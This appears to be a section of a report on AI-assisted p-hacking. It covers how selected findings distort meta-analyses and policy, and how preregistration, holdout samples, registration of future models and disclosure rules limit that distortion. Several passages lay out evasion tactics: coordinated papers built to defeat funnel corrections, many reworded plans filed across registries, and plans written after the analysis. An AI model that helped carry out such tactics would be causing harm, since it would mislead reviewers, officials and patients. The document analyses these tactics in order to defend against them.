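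Even if the rule took effect, it would not govern the most likely form of AI-assisted p-hacking, in which a human expert presents an analysis that an agent helped to find. Furman confirms that Rule 702 already applies when a testifying expert uses AI to reach a conclusion. The redraft's explanatory note suggests questions for judges to ask, including what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit its output. A judge could usefully ask a human expert these questions under Rule 702, but the answers would not reveal a search that a consultant had run without the expert's knowledge.

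## How selected findings enter reviews and policy

A judge can examine an expert's analysis closely, whereas doctors and officials usually rely on summaries of many studies. Pooling studies gives a more precise estimate, but if interested parties have selected some of the results, it can make a false finding look much stronger than it did in any single paper.

### From a paper to a policy

Suppose a coffee company wants the government to recommend coffee for memory. The company uses an AI analyst to search public survey data for a favourable result, and a journal publishes it. Researchers then include the paper in a systematic review, which gathers all the studies that meet fixed criteria, and combine the studies' estimates in a meta-analysis. An expert panel bases a dietary guideline on the pooled estimate, and a government assessment cites the guideline. Nobody at these later stages sees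 the analyses the company rejected.

Xu, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the impact of trial retractions on the healthcare evidence ecosystem*, traced 1,330 retracted randomised trials to 847 systematic reviews and recalculated 3,902 meta-analyses without those trials. The pooled effect changed direction in 8.4% of the meta-analyses, and its statistical significance changed in 16.0%. Meta-analyses of few studies were the most vulnerable. In 157 documents, guideline writers had used evidence from 68 of the distorted reviews.

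These figures do not measure p-hacking, because journals retract trials for many reasons and removing a sound trial can also change a pooled result. Journals may never retract a p-hacked paper whose calculations are correct. Mo, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, cite a finding that only 5% of reviews affected by retractions were later corrected.

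### Pooling honest and selected studies

Suppose ten honest studies of coffee and memory find an average effect of zero. Each has a standard error of 0.10 standard deviations. Ten selected studies with the same standard error each report a benefit of 0.22 (p = 0.03). A standard meta-analysis weights each study by 1/SE², where SE is its standard error, so all 20 count equally and the pooled effect is 0.11. If the studies are independent, the standard error of the pooled effect is 0.10/√20, or 0.0224, and

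*z* = 0.11/0.0224 = 4.9

The pooled p-value is below 0.000001, although no selected study had a p-value below 0.02. A random-effects model, which allows the true effect to differ between studies, would reduce *z* to about 3.7 if the honest results vary as much as chance predicts. Even four selected studies alongside the ten honest ones would give a significant pooled effect (*z* = 2.4).

### Ten papers from one dataset

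The calculation assumes that every study observed different people. Suppose instead that the ten selected papers all analyse one public survey, like the formulaic NHANES papers. If *m* estimates each have variance *v* and any two have correlation *r*, the variance of their average is

*v*(1 + (*m* − 1)*r*)/*m*

Averaging ten independent estimates (*r* = 0) reduces the variance to a tenth, but if the estimates are perfectly correlated (*r* = 1), averaging doesn't reduce the variance at all, and the ten papers provide no more information than one.

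| Treatment of the ten selected papers | Pooled effect | Standard error | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| As ten independent studies | 0.11 | 0.022 | 4.9 |
| As ten papers with equal weight, allowing for perfect correlation | 0.11 | 0.052 | 2.1 |
| As one study | 0.02 | 0.030 | 0.7 |

Counting the papers as one study cuts the weight of the false estimate of 0.22 from one half to one eleventh, but it does not correct the estimate.

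Cochrane tells reviewers to count each study once, even if several reports describe it. *How publish-or-perish culture drives evidence fragmentation in oncology* describes a case in which hidden duplicate publication inflated a treatment's apparent benefit by 23%. Overlap is harder to handle when different teams use different parts of the same data. *Double-counting of populations in evidence synthesis in public health* found no guidance on how a meta-analysis should account for this overlap.

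Reviewers need a rule for choosing among overlapping studies because they might otherwise choose estimates that fit their own beliefs, as *Causal Assessment of Income Inequality on Self‐Rated Health and All‐Cause Mortality* warns. *Efficacy and safety of maternal RSV vaccination*, a review of a vaccine against a respiratory virus, used one such rule. For each group of overlapping studies, the reviewers put one in the main analysis, chosen for its size, quality and coverage, and used the others only to check whether the result held.

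Double-counting may be uncommon in many fields. *An umbrella review of the evidence* linking oral health to other diseases found dependent data in only 3.74% of the meta-analyses it examined. But where overlap is common, the errors can be severe. *A resource of "bottom-line" variant associations for 1,281 complex traits* found that pooling published genetic studies without correcting for shared samples produced associations that were mostly false positives.

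### How corrections for publication bias can fail

Reviewers have long known that journals prefer significant results, and they use two main kinds of correction. A funnel plot shows each study's estimate against its precision. Without selection, small studies scatter widely on both sides of the true effect and large ones lie close to it, which gives the plot a symmetrical funnel shape. If small studies with unfavourable results are missing, the funnel is lopsided. Reviewers can then fit a line,

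estimate = *b*₀ + *b*₁ × SE

and use *b*₀, the predicted result of a study with no sampling error, as the corrected effect. If coffee has no effect and every published study only just reaches significance, each estimate is about twice its standard error. The line then passes through zero, which is the right answer.

A selection model estimates how much more likely significant results are to be published than non-significant ones, and adjusts for the difference. If coffee had no effect, about 2.5% of studies would find a significant benefit, but half of the 20 studies above did. A selection model could attribute the excess to selective publication and move the pooled effect towards zero. The funnel method would not work here because all 20 studies have the same standard error.

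According to *Modelling publication bias and p-hacking* (2019), selection models capture publication bias almost perfectly, but p-hacking is much harder to model. Publication bias determines which results appear, whereas p-hacking changes the results themselves, and often their standard errors.

Irsova, Bom and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious precision in meta-analysis of observational research*, studied what happens when analysts' choices make standard errors too small. An analyst who treats pupils in the same class as independent, for example, will usually report too small a standard error. Halving the standard error quadruples a study's weight without adding any data. Suppose the ten selected coffee papers all still report an effect of 0.22, but their standard errors range from 0.05 to 0.11. A funnel line through those papers would be flat, so the correction would leave the effect at 0.22.

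In one set of simulations, some simulated researchers swapped a relevant control variable for a less relevant one to reach significance. When this distorted the standard errors enough, the usual methods of combining studies, including those meant to correct for publication bias, did worse than a plain average of the estimates. Irsova and colleagues propose replacing each study's reported variance with the variance predicted from its sample size, since recruiting more people is usually harder than changing a model. The method gave an estimate closer to zero than a standard funnel correction in 71% of 239 meta-analyses where sample size predicted variance well. The true effects in those meta-analyses are unknown, but a smaller comparison with preregistered replications also favoured the method.

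The method assumes that researchers haven't chosen the sample size to get a particular result, but researchers using public surveys can do this by choosing which years to include.

An interested party with an AI analyst could go further and plan a whole set of papers. It could choose specifications with a range of estimates and standard errors, some highly significant and a few not significant, so that together they resemble honest research on a real effect. The funnel plot would be symmetrical, and p-values would not cluster just below 0.05. This is a prediction from how corrections for selective reporting work, not a documented case. The party would need enough suitable data and enough apparently independent authors to publish the papers.

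### Whether p-hacking changes the conclusions of reviews

Head and colleagues provide the main evidence that p-hacking does limited damage to meta-analyses. Without p-hacking, there should be no more p-values between 0.045 and 0.05 than between 0.04 and 0.045. In medical and health papers, they found 1,785 in the higher range and 1,477 in the lower, which suggests p-hacking. Across all fields, however, only about a quarter of significant p-values were above 0.025, whereas half would be if researchers were studying only nonexistent effects.

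The team then examined 12 datasets from published meta-analyses. Nine showed clear evidence of a real effect, and only one showed significant signs of p-hacking, which might have inflated the estimate but probably did not change the overall conclusion. All 12 concerned sexual selection, a topic in evolutionary biology, so they provide little evidence about research on drugs or chemical safety.

Head and colleagues gave two reasons why meta-analyses might withstand p-hacking. Small studies are the most susceptible but receive little weight. Meta-analyses also often use results that were not the original paper's main focus, so its authors had less reason to p-hack them. Neither reason applies well when an AI analyst searches a large public dataset. A survey of thousands of people receives a lot of weight, and more data does not remove the bias left by the chosen specification, as the example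 of coffee and smoking showed. An agent can also search minor outcomes as easily as major ones. The test for p-hacking would miss a search that continued until p reached 0.01.

*Does p-Hacking Mitigate or Exacerbate the Effects of Publication Bias?* supports the optimistic view by arguing that p-hacking can partly offset publication bias. If journals publish almost only significant results, the published estimates are far too large on average. A researcher who pushes a nearly significant result just over the threshold adds a comparatively small estimate, which lowers the average. The paper estimates from a model that p-hacking reduced publication bias by up to 54% in research on behavioural nudges, but increased it by 27% in research on development aid and growth.

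This possible benefit applies only to average estimates, since p-hacking can still increase the number of false positives. The model also assumes that researchers wouldn't find it worthwhile to turn an estimate of zero into a significant one, even to get published. The model's general results don't depend on this assumption, but AI analysts make the assumption less realistic. The paper also finds that repeating whole experiments until one succeeds never reduces the bias and often increases it.

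Head and colleagues' conclusion probably still holds for questions with large real effects and many independent studies. It is much less reassuring where effects are small, studies are few or most papers use the same dataset.

### AI tools that read the literature

AI agents also search for papers, summarise them and suggest what to study next. In *Dead Science Walking*, Chauhan (2026) argues that these agents can amplify the bias in published research. Chauhan defines a "null result gap" as the share of hypotheses the literature presents as successful minus the share that hold up. For psychology, Chauhan estimates the gap at 92% minus 36%, or 56 percentage points. The estimate is rough, partly because a failed replication doesn't prove that the original finding was false.

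Chauhan then assumes that an agent favours positive results by a factor of 1.4 when it retrieves papers, 1.3 when it summarises them and 1.2 when it evaluates ideas. Multiplying these factors gives an amplification of 2.18, or 1.52 with more cautious values. Chauhan based the factors loosely on related research and did not measure them in a working system, so they only illustrate how small biases might compound.

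Early studies supported ego depletion, the theory that using self-control leaves people with less of it, but a large preregistered replication found little evidence for it. An AI agent that retrieves only the early papers could recommend a programme based on the theory without inventing anything. Chauhan cites a study in which ChatGPT-4o-mini wrote 6,510 quality reports on 217 retracted or otherwise questionable papers and never mentioned the problems. Much stronger models now exist, and access to a retraction database should prevent many such errors, but the database won't include p-hacked papers that haven't been retracted.

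Writing for the Berkeley Initiative for Transparency in the Social Sciences (BITSS), Weech (2026) warns in *Research-grade AI* that AI synthesis is very risky unless someone first checks whether the studies are reproducible. In a recent project, researchers re-analysed the data behind 143 social-science papers and reproduced 74% of them at least approximately, but only 54% precisely. BITSS would like a tool that automatically runs a paper's code on its data, so that reviewers could pool only the results it reproduces.

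Such a tool would catch coding mistakes and some invented results, but not p-hacking, because a selected specification gives the same answer every time someone reruns it. An AI tool also can't summarise results that researchers never released. BITSS examined more than 5,000 hypotheses that economists had registered before running trials, and could trace only 42% to public results eight or nine years later.

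AI-written reviews can also create a false impression of agreement. Lin, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Stop DDoS Attacking the Research Community with AI-Generated Survey Papers*, examined ten recent review articles on one machine-learning topic and found that pairs of reviews shared 60% to 70% of their references on average. The overlap doesn't prove that AI wrote them, but a reader who treats them as ten separate judgements would count much of the evidence more than once.

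### Screening studies and reviewing tools

*INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) gives medical reviewers a standard way to look for untrustworthy trials. The tool's 21 checks cover retractions and other notices, the conduct of the trial, its text and figures, and its results. Reviewers ask, for example, whether recruitment was implausibly fast or participant numbers are inconsistent. They exclude trials that raise serious concerns, and test whether the review's conclusion depends on trials that raise lesser ones.

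This kind of screening can change a review's conclusions. During the COVID-19 pandemic, early reviews suggested that the drug ivermectin greatly reduced deaths. Mo and colleagues describe how Cochrane reviewers applied similar checks and excluded more than 40% of the candidate trials. The remaining trials showed no clear effect on deaths. Government advisers face the same problem. Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence reversed a recommendation for the Fetal Pillow, a device used in some caesarean births, after a journal retracted a trial of it. Wilkinson and colleagues think a trustworthiness check might have kept the trial out of the original recommendation.

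INSPECT-SR would catch little p-hacking. It covers only randomised trials, although Wilkinson and colleagues plan versions for other kinds of study, and it does not assess conflicts of interest or the risk of bias. It compares a trial's registration with the published paper, which could reveal a changed outcome, but most analyses of public surveys have no registration. Suchak and colleagues note that the data and statistics in such papers may be sound in isolation, so checks for fabrication can miss the problem.

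Screening is also slow. Testers took a median of 45 minutes per trial, and the guidance recommends two independent reviewers, so screening 20 trials would take about 30 hours of work. Mo and colleagues suggest using AI to pick out trials that need closer human inspection. They warn that false alarms could damage researchers' reputations, and that people who fabricate trials could learn to pass the checks.

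Other rules govern reviewers' own use of AI. The main guidance is RAISE (Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis). Its second version appeared as three papers in summer 2025, and its developers have since updated it twice, according to slides published by the National Academies. Flemyng (2025) sets out a joint position by Cochrane and three other review organisations, based on version 2.1, then still in development. Reviewers remain responsible for the whole review, and Cochrane says they must report their use of AI and ensure that it doesn't compromise their methods. In March 2026 Cochrane issued guidance on using AI at each stage of a review. Knowledgespeak's *Cochrane selects Laser AI and Nested Knowledge for evidence synthesis platform study* reports that Cochrane is also testing two tools chosen from 48 submissions. A review could follow all these rules and still pool p-hacked studies,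 because the rules don't cover how the original researchers chose their results.

### False beliefs and general distrust

Officials who believe p-hacked studies may recommend something that doesn't work. They may also ignore honest research if they know that many studies are p-hacked but can't tell which.

This second effect can be large. As calculated earlier, a significant result from one planned test with 80% power multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16. Suppose half of all studies instead come from searches that always find a significant result. A true hypothesis then produces a significant result 90% of the time, and a false one 52.5% of the time. A reader who can't tell the two kinds of study apart should multiply the odds by only 0.9/0.525, or about 1.7, even when the result comes from an honest study.

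This distrust is reasonable, but it can help a manufacturer that wants to avoid a new safety rule. Officials may decide that research on the product is too unreliable to act on, even if the independent studies that found harm were sound.

Distrust is better documented among researchers than among policymakers. Lin and colleagues fear that even good review articles will lose readers' trust. Spick, Onoja and colleagues report in *Quantifying new threats to health and biomedical literature integrity* (2026) that publishers are discouraging submissions based on open health datasets because so many recent ones are misleading. Restrictions like those at Frontiers can therefore keep out even a careful analysis that corrects an earlier false finding.

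## Preregistration and registered reports

Honest researchers can avoid some of this distrust by proving that they chose their analysis before they could know its result. The two main ways to do this are preregistration and registered reports. Both work best when the data don't exist yet. They are much weaker against a party with a stake in the result that already has the data and an AI analyst to search them.

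### How the two procedures work

To preregister the pizza study, a researcher writes a plan before the first guest arrives. The plan states the hypothesis, the main outcome (slices eaten), the number of guests, the reasons for excluding anyone, the control variables and the statistical test. The researcher files it with a registry such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework (OSF), which keeps a dated copy. If the paper reports trips to the buffet instead of slices, anyone who opens the plan can see the switch. The researcher may still explore the data, provided the paper says which analyses were unplanned.

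Preregistration exposes a change of plan but does not make anyone publish a null result. A registered report addresses that problem by having the journal decide whether to publish before the data are collected. The researcher submits the introduction and methods, and reviewers criticise the design while it can still be improved. If the journal approves the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the result, as long as the researcher carries out the study as agreed. Reviewers later read the finished paper mainly to check that the study followed the plan.

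Once a journal has accepted the study plan, an author who only needs a publication has no reason to p-hack. A company that needs a favourable finding still has a reason, and it can withdraw the paper if the result is unwelcome. The journal could discourage withdrawal by publishing the accepted plan with a notice that the paper was withdrawn.

Registration does not always involve a detailed plan. Psychologists usually mean a full analysis plan when they say "preregistration", but the plan is optional in the American Economic Association's registry, and only about half of registrants include one. Entries on ClinicalTrials.gov, the main American registry of medical trials, include the main outcomes but need not include a complete analysis plan. Investigators can edit an entry at any time, and the registry keeps the old versions but displays the newest.

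### Positive results in registered reports

In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) compared 71 registered reports in psychology with a random sample of 152 ordinary psychology papers that tested hypotheses. The first hypothesis was supported in 44% of the registered reports and 96% of the ordinary papers. Scheel and colleagues consider less publication bias in registered reports, fewer false positives or both a plausible explanation for the difference.

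Another possibility is that researchers use registered reports for riskier hypotheses, or to retest findings they already doubt. A short calculation shows how much this could explain. If a share *h* of the hypotheses is true, and studies have 80% power and a 5% false-positive rate, the share of positive results without any selection is

0.8*h* + 0.05(1 − *h*)

The 44% figure for registered reports fits a field in which about half the hypotheses are true. No value of *h* gives the 96% for ordinary papers, because even if every hypothesis were true, only 80% of the studies would detect the effect. Riskier hypotheses in registered reports may therefore explain part of the gap, but not all of it. Ordinary papers must also reflect some selection, although the comparison can't separate p-hacking from journals' reluctance to publish null results.

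### Registration with and without an analysis plan

In *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024) collected 15,992 test statistics from 314 articles on randomised trials, published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Researchers had registered 83 of the trials before they ended, and 44 of those registrations included a detailed analysis plan. Registration alone made no detectable difference to the bunching of results just past the significance threshold, but trials with a detailed plan had less bunching around the 5% threshold.

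The link may not be causal, since careful researchers may be more likely to write plans. Brodeur and colleagues warn that it might disappear if journals made plans compulsory. Their definition of preregistration was also lenient, because it included registration shortly before a trial ended, when researchers may already have seen some of the data. Only 29 articles met the stricter definition of registering before the trial began, and their results also bunched just past the significance threshold.

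Registration alone appears more effective in drug trials. Decker and Ottaviani (2023), in *Preregistration and Credibility of Clinical Trials*, examined 10,120 p-values for the main outcomes of 4,810 trials. Trials registered after they had started showed a jump in the number of results at the 5% threshold, but those registered on time did not. The difference persisted among trials by the same sponsor, which makes it less likely that registration merely identifies the more honest companies.

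The two findings are compatible if the benefit depends on how much freedom a registration removes. A drug trial usually has one or two main outcomes, so naming them in advance removes much of that freedom. The economics articles reported an average of 51 test statistics each, and a brief registry entry leaves open most of the choices behind those statistics. However, both studies test for bunching, and such tests would miss a search that continued well past the significance threshold.

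### Heart trials before and after 2000

Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, studied 55 large trials of drugs and supplements funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with two of the 25 later trials (8%). All of the later trials and none of the earlier ones had registered before publication on ClinicalTrials.gov, which opened in 2000.

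Of the 25 later trials, 12 reported a significant benefit on at least one cardiovascular measure other than the main outcome. If their investigators had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, the success rate might have been similar to the rate before 2000.

Kaplan and Irvin found that the later trials used placebos about as often as the earlier ones, so tougher comparisons do not explain the drop. A loss of industry support does not explain it either, since companies contributed money or drugs to 23 of the 25 later trials. But fewer promising heart drugs were in development by then, which could have lowered the success rate without any change in reporting.

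The trials also differed in what they measured. Ten of the 17 early successes were for intermediate outcomes such as blood pressure, weight or the condition of an artery, which are easier to improve than survival. Among trials whose main outcome was death or an illness such as stroke, successes still fell from seven of 14 to one of 21.

Timing is a more serious problem. Eighteen of the 25 later trials were funded before 2000, so their investigators could not have used the registry when they designed them. Registration may still have fixed the outcomes before anyone saw the results, but registering before publication is a much weaker condition than registering before the trial. The study is consistent with the idea that registration curbs selective reporting, but it can't show how much of the fall registration caused.

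### Registration and company money

Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, tested whether registration restrains parties with a stake in the results. The study compared trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals but had different funders. For example, Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials Wyeth funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Across all the drugs, a product appeared 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial.

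Adding unpublished trials removed most of this advantage, so companies seem to have gained more by leaving unfavourable trials unpublished than by manipulating the analysis. The advantage shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require registration, and it was smaller among registered trials. Registration makes it harder for a company to conceal that a trial took place, but other transparency rules changed in the same period, so registration may not be the only cause of the decline.

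### Uptake and broken plans

Many researchers still don't register in time. Brodeur and colleagues found that the share of economics trials registered before they ended rose from less than 15% in 2018 to 40% in 2021. Cristea, Naudet and colleagues checked a random sample of 130 health trials published in 2024 (*Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*). Researchers had registered 69 (53%) before the trial started or within 30 days afterwards. Late registrations came a median of 632 days after the start. Journals published 24 of the trials that weren't registered in time even though their own instructions required timely registration.

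Registering in time did not guarantee that researchers kept to the plan. Cristea and colleagues found substantial differences between the registered and published main outcomes in 24 of the 69 trials. The problem is worse in studies without random assignment, which are closer to the survey analyses that an AI agent can mass-produce. Song, Jespersen and colleagues, in *Outcome Switching in Observational Studies of Interventions*, found switched outcomes in 60 of 127 registered studies, only one of which gave a reason. In 54 of the 60, the changes went beyond leaving out a planned outcome, and in 43 of those 54 (80%) they favoured significant results.

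Anyone could have found these switches by comparing two public documents, but reviewers seldom make the comparison. *RegCheck* (Cummins, Clarke and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which only about a third of medical reviewers had consulted a trial registry in the previous two years. Because the comparison is tedious, it is a good task for a language model.

### AI that compares papers with their plans

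In *Detection and Monitoring of Outcome Reporting Changes Using a Large Language Model*, Bulovic, Wunnava and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare the first and last registry entries of 27,227 drug trials. In 40.7% of the trials, it found changes to the main outcomes after the trial had started. The rate was 47.7% for industry-funded trials and 32.9% for the rest.

Investigators may have a good reason to revise an outcome before they see any results, so a change does not prove manipulation. The model also made mistakes, especially on modified outcomes, which were the most common change. On 100 trials that people had checked, its F1 score was 0.67 for modified outcomes and 0.88 for added ones.

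RegCheck, which Cummins and colleagues built, compares a study's preregistered plan with its paper. The user chooses what to compare, such as the sample size or the main outcome. The software splits both documents into short passages and retrieves the ones most relevant to each item. A language model then classifies the paper as deviating from the plan, matching it or giving too little information. It assesses each item separately so that a mistake about the hypotheses doesn't affect its assessment of the statistics. Every verdict links to word-for-word quotations that the user can check.

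In an invented example, a diabetes trial's registered main outcome was the average change in blood sugar, but the reported one was the share of patients whose blood sugar fell below a certain level. The tool flagged this switch, as well as a change in the kidney function limit from 30 to 45, which a tired reviewer could easily miss.

Cummins and colleagues report good results from using the tool informally but don't yet guarantee its accuracy. They are now testing whether it agrees with human checkers as often as the checkers agree with each other. The tool will be endorsed in the next version of INSPECT-SR, the checklist for identifying untrustworthy trials. Scienceverse offers a simpler program, Papercheck, that fetches a study's plan from AsPredicted so reviewers can read it beside the manuscript.

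Such tools make it harder to depart from a plan unnoticed. They can't detect when a plan was written to fit a result the authors already had, because that plan will match the paper.

### Registering after the analysis

Suppose a coffee company downloads a public health survey and has an agent run 100 specifications. One of them links coffee to better memory, with *p* = 0.01. The agent writes a plan for that specification, including a theory of why coffee should help, and the company registers it. A month later the company publishes a "preregistered" study that follows the plan exactly. The false preregistration makes the finding look stronger than one from an honest study that had no plan.

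Even honest researchers can struggle to prove that they filed a plan before analysing their data. Brodeur and colleagues filed the plan for their own study after collecting the test statistics but, they say, before analysing them. They couldn't prove this, so they asked readers to treat the study as exploratory.

Automatic timestamps don't prove that researchers wrote a plan before seeing any results. In *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression*, a September 2026 paper on shrinking language models, the researchers stored each plan in Git, a system that records successive versions of files. They designed a script to block the commands that produce or publish a paper unless a plan predated the final experiment. The paper concedes that a timestamp is "a record, not a gate". An agent could still run many experiments, write a plan around the best one, then repeat that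 experiment as the "final" one. Git also lets users set the dates on their own records, so an outside service has to confirm when a plan arrived.

A more reliable solution is for data holders to release data only after receiving an analysis plan. If the data are already in circulation, the registry could show when the researchers first got access, and readers could treat any analysis planned after that date as exploratory. This requires a log of who accessed the data and when, and someone could still get a copy from a colleague. Neither measure helps with NHANES surveys that have been public for years, but researchers could file plans for the next survey before its release.

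A company that runs its own trial controls both the data and the dates, so an independent body would have to hold the results until the company had filed its plan.

### Holding back part of the data

A data holder can also let researchers freely explore one part of a dataset and reserve the rest, called a holdout sample, for a single final test.

Suppose a survey has given a memory test to 10,000 people, half of whom drink coffee, and coffee has no effect. The data holder picks 5,000 people at random, again half of them coffee drinkers, and releases their records. A company's agent tries 1,000 specifications and finds one in which coffee drinkers score 0.08 standard deviations higher (*p* = 0.005). The company submits the code for that specification, and the data holder runs it on the other 5,000 people. Because chance patterns in the first half don't predict those in the second, the chance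 of a significant result in coffee's favour is 2.5%, however many specifications the agent tried.

The drawback is a smaller sample for the final test. The table shows the chance of detecting a real benefit of 0.06 standard deviations, assuming the researchers submit the right specification.

| People released for exploration | People held back | Standard error in the final test | Chance of detecting the benefit |
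|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10,000 | 0.020 | 85% |
| 3,000 | 7,000 | 0.024 | 71% |
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 0.028 | 56% |
| 7,000 | 3,000 | 0.037 | 38% |

The protection disappears if the company can keep testing on the held-back data. With 28 independent attempts, it would again have an even chance of getting at least one false result in its favour. The data holder must therefore allow only one attempt or publish the number of attempts.

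A holdout also can't correct bias that affects both halves of the data, so it can confirm that a difference exists but not what caused it. In the earlier example, coffee drinkers looked less healthy by 0.02 standard deviations because they smoked more. If a data holder split that survey of 200,000 people in two, a specification that ignored smoking would still have almost a 90% chance of showing statistically significant harm from coffee in the held-back half.

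### Many plans and vague plans

Even if the company can't see the next survey in advance, it can have an AI model write 28 plans, each for a different measure of health, and file them all before the data come out. If the tests are independent, it has an even chance of at least one false result in its favour. It can then publish that study with a genuine, correctly dated plan and not mention the other 27.

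According to Thomas and colleagues, AsPredicted flags and blocks near-duplicate plans, and OSF makes plans public after an embargo. But a language model can easily reword a plan, and the company can spread its plans across several registries and employees. A better defence would be for registries to verify who is behind each plan and show how many plans that party had filed for the same data and how many it had abandoned. Readers who knew about all 28 plans could apply the Bonferroni correction and require *p* < 0.0018. An abandoned plan alone would not be evidence of cheating, since honest projects also run out of money or time.

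Alternatively, the company could file one plan that leaves the important choices open. "We will adjust for relevant lifestyle factors and exclude unreliable responses" sounds responsible but permits 768 specifications if there are eight possible lifestyle factors and three ways to define an unreliable response. Vagueness is already normal without AI. Song and colleagues found that only 23 of their 127 studies had fully defined the main outcome, including how and when the researchers would measure it and how they would summarise it for each group.

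Registered reports are stronger than preregistration here because reviewers can demand precise choices before they accept the plan. A registry could get a similar effect by requiring finished analysis code, tested on made-up data. Coding agents have made this much less work for honest researchers. A registry could also have several agents carry out a written plan on the same made-up data, and return the plan to its authors if the results differed.

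### Committing to the next model

Even if texts have been public for years, the labels a future language model will give them don't exist yet. Thomas and colleagues use this fact to prevent LLM hacking, the search for a model or prompt that gives the wanted result.

The researcher first develops the prompt and settings on current models, then registers them along with the statistical test, the rule for handling unusable answers and a precise description of which future models will qualify. The description might name several model families and set a maximum price and a minimum benchmark score. After registering, the researcher waits for the first qualifying model and runs the registered analysis on it. Someone who registered on a random day between August 2025 and May 2026 would have waited a median of about ten days.

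Thomas and colleagues tested the idea on their two tasks where no real effect existed, running 11 combinations of prompt and settings on successive models. They counted a hack as blocked if a combination gave a false effect on one model but not on the next.

| Test | False effects that could have carried over | Blocked on the next model |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting AI-written peer reviews | 23 | 17 (73.9%) |
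| Comparing calories on two days | 44 | 32 (72.7%) |
| Registered test on the first new model, both tasks | 7 | 6 (85.7%) |

The samples are small, and the 95% confidence intervals for the first two rates run from about 54% to 88% and from 58% to 84%. The seven cases in the registered test also appear in the rows above it, so they aren't additional evidence. A more calculating researcher might register whichever combination had worked best on the latest model, or most often in the past, but the protocol still blocked at least 60% of hacks in those cases. It blocked at least half when only one company's models qualified. In the calorie task, real effects carried over to the next model about as often as they reappeared when the same model analysed a fresh sample.

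Blocking 73% of hacks seems less impressive given that the bar for a false effect was low enough to be met easily by chance. In the calorie task, 24% of all usable combinations of model, prompt and settings produced a false effect, compared with 27% of those that had worked on the previous model. Searching the previous model had therefore given the researcher almost no advantage, which is the protocol's purpose. In the peer-review task, the figures were 12% and 26%, so the search still helped.

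The remaining risk is large if a party can file several plans. If each hack has a 27% chance of carrying over, three independent plans would give a 62% chance of at least one false effect. Waiting for a newer model without registering a plan would not help. Four of the six models released after the team registered its plan still gave a false effect with at least one combination, and a researcher free to search could have found it.

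The protocol has been tested on only two yes-or-no tasks, with 100 items each. It can't remove a biased definition in the codebook or errors that successive models share, such as a preference for longer texts. It also assumes that nobody can use the next model early. An AI company, or a partner with access before release, could try prompts on that model in private and then register the one that gave the result it wanted.

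## Disclosing funding, prompts and analysis logs

Preregistration can't reveal a search for favourable results that someone finished before filing the plan. Provenance disclosure is meant to make such searches visible by recording who paid for a result, which AI tools and prompts produced it, and which analyses the researchers ran along the way.

Take again the coffee company whose AI analyst runs 100 specifications and which publishes the one that links coffee to better memory.

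| Disclosure | What a reader learns | How the company can evade it |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | A coffee seller paid for the study and had a motive to search | Pay through a consultancy or trade group with a neutral name |
| Tools and prompts | Which model ran the analysis, and whether anyone asked it to find a benefit | Use a neutral prompt, or report only the last prompt |
| Analysis log | The company ran 100 specifications and reported one | Search in private, then log a single run |

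Readers can use the log to decide how much to discount the result, whereas the funding and the prompt may make them suspicious but give no basis for that decision. A reader who knows about all 100 analyses can apply the Bonferroni correction and require p < 0.0005 instead of p < 0.05.

### Who paid

Disclosing a study's sponsor doesn't show whether the study is biased, and it doesn't reveal other motives, such as an author's desire for a promotion.

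The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors, whose recommendations many medical journals follow, says authors should not list funders that contributed nothing to the work, since this would mislead readers (ICMJE, 2026). It also says that contracts for sponsored research should guarantee authors access to the data, and that when academics work with a company, at least one academic should have accessed the primary data. An academic who has the data can check the reported analysis but still may not know how many other analyses the company ran first.

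Collecting funding statements from a large literature is slow. DeBono, Amar and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model-based tool for identifying relationships to industry*, tested InfluenceMapper, a program that extracts the organisations named in a paper's disclosures and classifies their ties to the study and its authors. They ran it on 2,046 studies of whether benzene, cobalt and aspartame cause cancer. A person then judged that 320 of the organisations belonged to industry or received its money. These organisations had 770 separate ties to the studies or their authors. Depending on the substance, 4% to 8% of the studies disclosed industry funding.

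When InfluenceMapper reported a tie between an organisation and a study, it was right at least 98% of the time, though it was less accurate about individual authors. That figure doesn't account for disclosed ties that the program missed. The program reads only what authors disclose, so it could not have found Wyeth's hidden ghostwriters.

### Which tools and prompts

Most leading journals now have rules on AI. In *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, He and Bu (2025) examined 5,114 journals and found that, in January 2025, 3,556 required authors to disclose AI use. By October, nearly 800 more required it. Springer Nature, Elsevier and Wiley have updated their guidelines.

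ICMJE's *Use of AI by Authors* advises journals to require authors to disclose AI use at submission and describe it in both the cover letter and the article. The general principle in ICMJE's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in Publishing* is that users should name the tool and its purpose. It doesn't mention prompts or logs. Some journals ask for more detail. PJOHNS, a Philippine journal of ear, nose and throat surgery, says in its *Use of Artificial Intelligence* policy that authors who use AI for analysis should provide the full prompt, the date and time, and the tool's version.

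Economics journals have stronger rules about data than about AI. The AEA's *Data and Code Availability Policy* covers the replication package, the files others need to reproduce the published results. Authors don't have to include analyses they rejected. According to BioRender's *American Economic Review*, a software company's summary of that journal's rules, the journal requires authors to disclose AI help with text but doesn't separately address AI help with data.

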